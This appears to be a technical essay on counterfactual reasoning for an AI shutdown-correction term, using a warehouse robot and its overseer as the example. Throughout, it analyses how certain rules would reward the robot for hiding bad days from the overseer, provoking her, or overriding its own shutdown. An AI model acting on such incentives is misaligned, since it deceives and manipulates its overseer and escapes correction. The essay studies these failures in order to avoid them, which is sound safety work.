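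Forbidding some background variables to change, as de Aguas and Jullum do, is like giving them infinite weight, but the variables they belong to can still change. In de Aguas and Jullum's income model, only the background variable for education could differ, yet working hours rose with an average probability of 0.77 among the imagined people who reached the higher income, because education affects hours. Similarly, if only the slip may differ, her order will still change. To keep the order fixed, the engineer must also fix the order's own background variable and everything upstream of it.

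### Following the gradient of a shutdown decoder

A world model such as Dreamer has no separate background variable for the overseer's decision. An engineer could train a decoder that reads "shut down" from the latent state z and then search for a nearby state z′ by minimising

‖z′ − z‖² + λ(decoded shutdown − 1)².

In the celebrity experiment, the method closest to this one is the search without a causal graph. It produced the most typical-looking people but changed the background variables more than twice as much as backtracking did. In the warehouse log, a shutdown typically results from an order, and the latent-space search could introduce an order through the decoder, the distance or an added penalty.

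A decoder trained on the ordinary log learns to treat an order as good evidence of a shutdown. If the latent state is described additively, with noise about equal in every direction, the decoder's gradient points roughly along the old shutdown vector, so the search adds about 0.917 of an order for every unit of shutdown. Training the decoder on shutdowns decided by a coin flip would remove this source of the added order.

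Distance in the latent space also doesn't depend on which events cause which. If the same numbers help encode the order and the shutdown, the shortest move to a state that decodes as a shutdown may change both. The search can also find a meaningless state that decodes as a shutdown, so the engineer may add a penalty for unusual states. Because the log contains 100 shutdowns with an order and 9 without, this penalty also makes the search more likely to return a state with an order.

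A closer counterpart to the method of Kladny and colleagues would search over the random draws that Dreamer makes during a rollout for ones that lead to a shutdown, without editing the latent state directly. All the learned dynamics would then stay in force. If the current state doesn't indicate whether an order or a fault is coming, searching for the most probable route would always return an order, while sampling would return a fault in 9 of 109 cases.

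Suppose again that the overseer walks over after 90% of faults and 10% of ordered stops. The predicted chance of a visit is then 10% using the most probable alternative and 17% using sampling, compared with 90% for a forced shutdown. Nobody appears to have published such a search for a shutdown variable, so these figures are predictions based on the log.

### The argument from training data

*Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical argument for backtracking. In its example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. To predict what would have happened if Tom had stayed upright, we could intervene to hold him up while the bus still brakes suddenly. The data probably contain no such event, so a network has little basis for predicting what follows. Backtracking would instead have the bus slow down gently, which is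 much more common.

The method first applies the plain intervention and checks whether the changed variable and all its causes have natural values, meaning values outside the extreme tails of what each mechanism normally produces. With the threshold ε at 0.001, the lowest and highest 0.1% count as unnatural. If every value is natural, the method keeps the interventional answer. Otherwise, it backtracks, looking for the smallest total change to the observed causes that makes every value natural. A change far upstream usually alters many variables downstream, so minimising the total change favours changes close to the event.

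The first test used three numbers, where the first affects the second and both affect the third. In one example, forcing a new value for the second number created an unfamiliar pair, and the network's prediction of the third was off by 2.31. After backtracking to the first number, the error was 0.03. Across the test set, the average error fell from 0.297 to 0.114.

Part of that improvement comes from leaving out cases where the method found no natural solution. The digit images allow a fairer comparison, because Hao and colleagues report the groups separately. Of 10,000 requested changes in brightness, 5,865 were already natural, and the two methods had almost the same error on these. Another 3,159 became natural after backtracking, which reduced their average brightness error from 8.95 to 4.49. The remaining 975 or so had no natural solution, and backtracking didn't help.

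The benefit of backtracking also grew with the strength of the causal link. In images of a teapot whose horizontal position and depth were causally related, backtracking reduced the depth error from 0.025 to 0.024 when the relationships were weak and from 0.100 to 0.058 when they were strong. The link between an order and an obedient robot's shutdown is among the strongest, so the argument from training data applies especially well to it.

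But these errors answer different questions, because each prediction is compared with the truth about the world its own method constructed. On a slow day when the robot shut down, a backtracking model might construct a good day and predict a score of 10 with no error, even though running on that slow day would have scored 4. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that forced counterfactuals are better at revealing the effects of specific actions when a model predicts them correctly, but they object to relying on these counterfactuals when the predictions are bad.

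### An incentive that appears all at once

Their rule has an odd effect on the warehouse robot. To apply it to yes-or-no variables, let a value count as natural if its probability, given its causes, is above 0.001. Suppose the robot almost never ignores an order, and hold its driving fixed, since the calculation is meant to evaluate that driving. After a shutdown on a slow day, a world where she gave the order and the robot kept running is unnatural. The smallest change that fixes this removes her order and keeps the day slow.

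That repair works as long as the probability q that she gives an order on a slow day is no higher than 0.999. Up to that point, the shutdown day scores 4 and the robot's overall value V stays at 8.8, which is better for plain behaviour than the 9.17 that resulted when plausibility set the weight on a good day. Above 0.999, a slow day without an order is also unnatural, so the search has to replace the slow day with a good one, and V jumps to about 10.

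A robot gains nothing by alarming its overseer a little, but it gains 1.2 by making her reaction almost certain. A test at moderate values of q would miss this incentive.

The same rule gives a different result if the robot's receiver misses one order in a hundred. Ignoring an order then counts as natural, so the method doesn't backtrack. In the imagined history she cuts the power, V is 8.8 − 0.6q, and the robot benefits from hiding slow days. A better receiver would remove its reason to hide them but give it a reason to provoke her as much as possible.

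### Prediction errors against incentives

We can compare the two dangers in the same units. Let x be the score that the model predicts for a slow day on which the robot keeps running despite a shutdown order. Under the forced reading, V is 8.8 + 0.2q(x − 4). If she cuts the power, the correct x is 1, and this value gives the robot a reason to hide slow days. If the network's training data include no ignored orders, its x could be almost anything. When x is 4, the robot has no reason to influence her, and when x is 10, it gains as much from provoking her as it does under full backtracking.

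An x of 10 is a plausible mistake, because days when the robot is running are usually good days in the log. A network that replaces an unfamiliar combination with a familiar one would then give the backtracking answer even when the question forces the change. So the forced reading protects the robot's overseer only if the model can predict what follows.

Coin-decided runs or a good simulator can bring x closer to the truth. But a backtracking model that rewrites the day rewards managing the news even when its predictions are all perfect, because the reward comes from valuing a slow day as a good one. For a correction term, this seems a strong reason to choose the forced reading and work on the missing data. Backtracking is better suited to diagnosis, such as finding out what would have had to be different for the overseer not to object. The naturalness check is also useful by itself, as a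 warning that a forced rollout has gone outside the range of the training data.

### The same answer for three wirings

Liu and colleagues describe a factory wired like the firing squad, in which one stop signal has halted two production lines, A and B. Under backtracking, B would have kept running if A had, but if an engineer overrides the stop on line A, B stays stopped.

Two other wirings would produce the same records.

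| Wiring | Line B if someone overrides A's stop | Line B under backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| One signal stops both lines | Stays stopped | Runs |
| A's stop triggers B's | Runs | Runs |
| B's stop triggers A's | Stays stopped | Runs |

The last column illustrates the result by von Kügelgen and colleagues that backtracking can't tell causal structures apart.

The problem becomes one of safety if a robot uses backtracking to evaluate "override my own shutdown". Overriding the shutdown would seem to remove the overseer's objection, but in fact she would still object and the robot would be ignoring her. An engineer also could not use backtracking questions to discover that a model has the causal arrow between order and shutdown reversed.

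Despite this insensitivity to structure, training with a wrong causal graph can change the answers. In the digit experiment, when Kladny and colleagues trained their networks with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed, the answers about thickness changed and began to depend on the weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares models that share the same background variables. A network trained with the wrong arrow learns different background variables, so the search measures distance differently. Learning which events go together is therefore not enough for a world model to give reliable backtracking answers.

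### When no lawful history exists

If a robot always obeys, backtracking has no solution for "the overseer ordered shutdown and the robot kept running". So if a designer holds the overseer's order fixed to stop the robot from gaining by changing it, the correction term is undefined for the most obedient robots.

A gradient search won't necessarily reveal this. Suppose the order and the shutdown are both 1 and always equal, and the engineer asks for a shutdown of 0 but penalizes changes to the order with a weight of 10,000. With λ = 1,000, the loss is 10,000(D − 1)² + 1,000D², where D is the order. The minimum is at D = 0.91, so the search returns a state in which the robot is still 91% shut down, and a rollout from there would mostly repeat what actually happened. The engineer therefore has to check how far the result is from the request. Hao and colleagues run such a check, and their failures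 rose from 794 to 1,166 per 10,000 digit images as they made the naturalness threshold a hundred times stricter.

One response is to backtrack whenever a lawful history exists and intervene only when none does, a proposal by the philosopher Tyrus Fisher that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite. Hao and colleagues use the opposite order and start with the intervention. For shutdown, Fisher's order is riskier because a lawful history nearly always exists if the overseer's decision is allowed to change. The robot would then almost always get the backtracking answer.

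The engineer could instead add a possible cause that doesn't involve her, such as the faulty receiver in the earlier warehouse calculation. De Aguas and Jullum prove that letting more background variables differ never makes a solvable question unsolvable, as long as the old alternatives remain possible. But the model still has to predict what she does after a failed order, so the log must include examples of failed orders.
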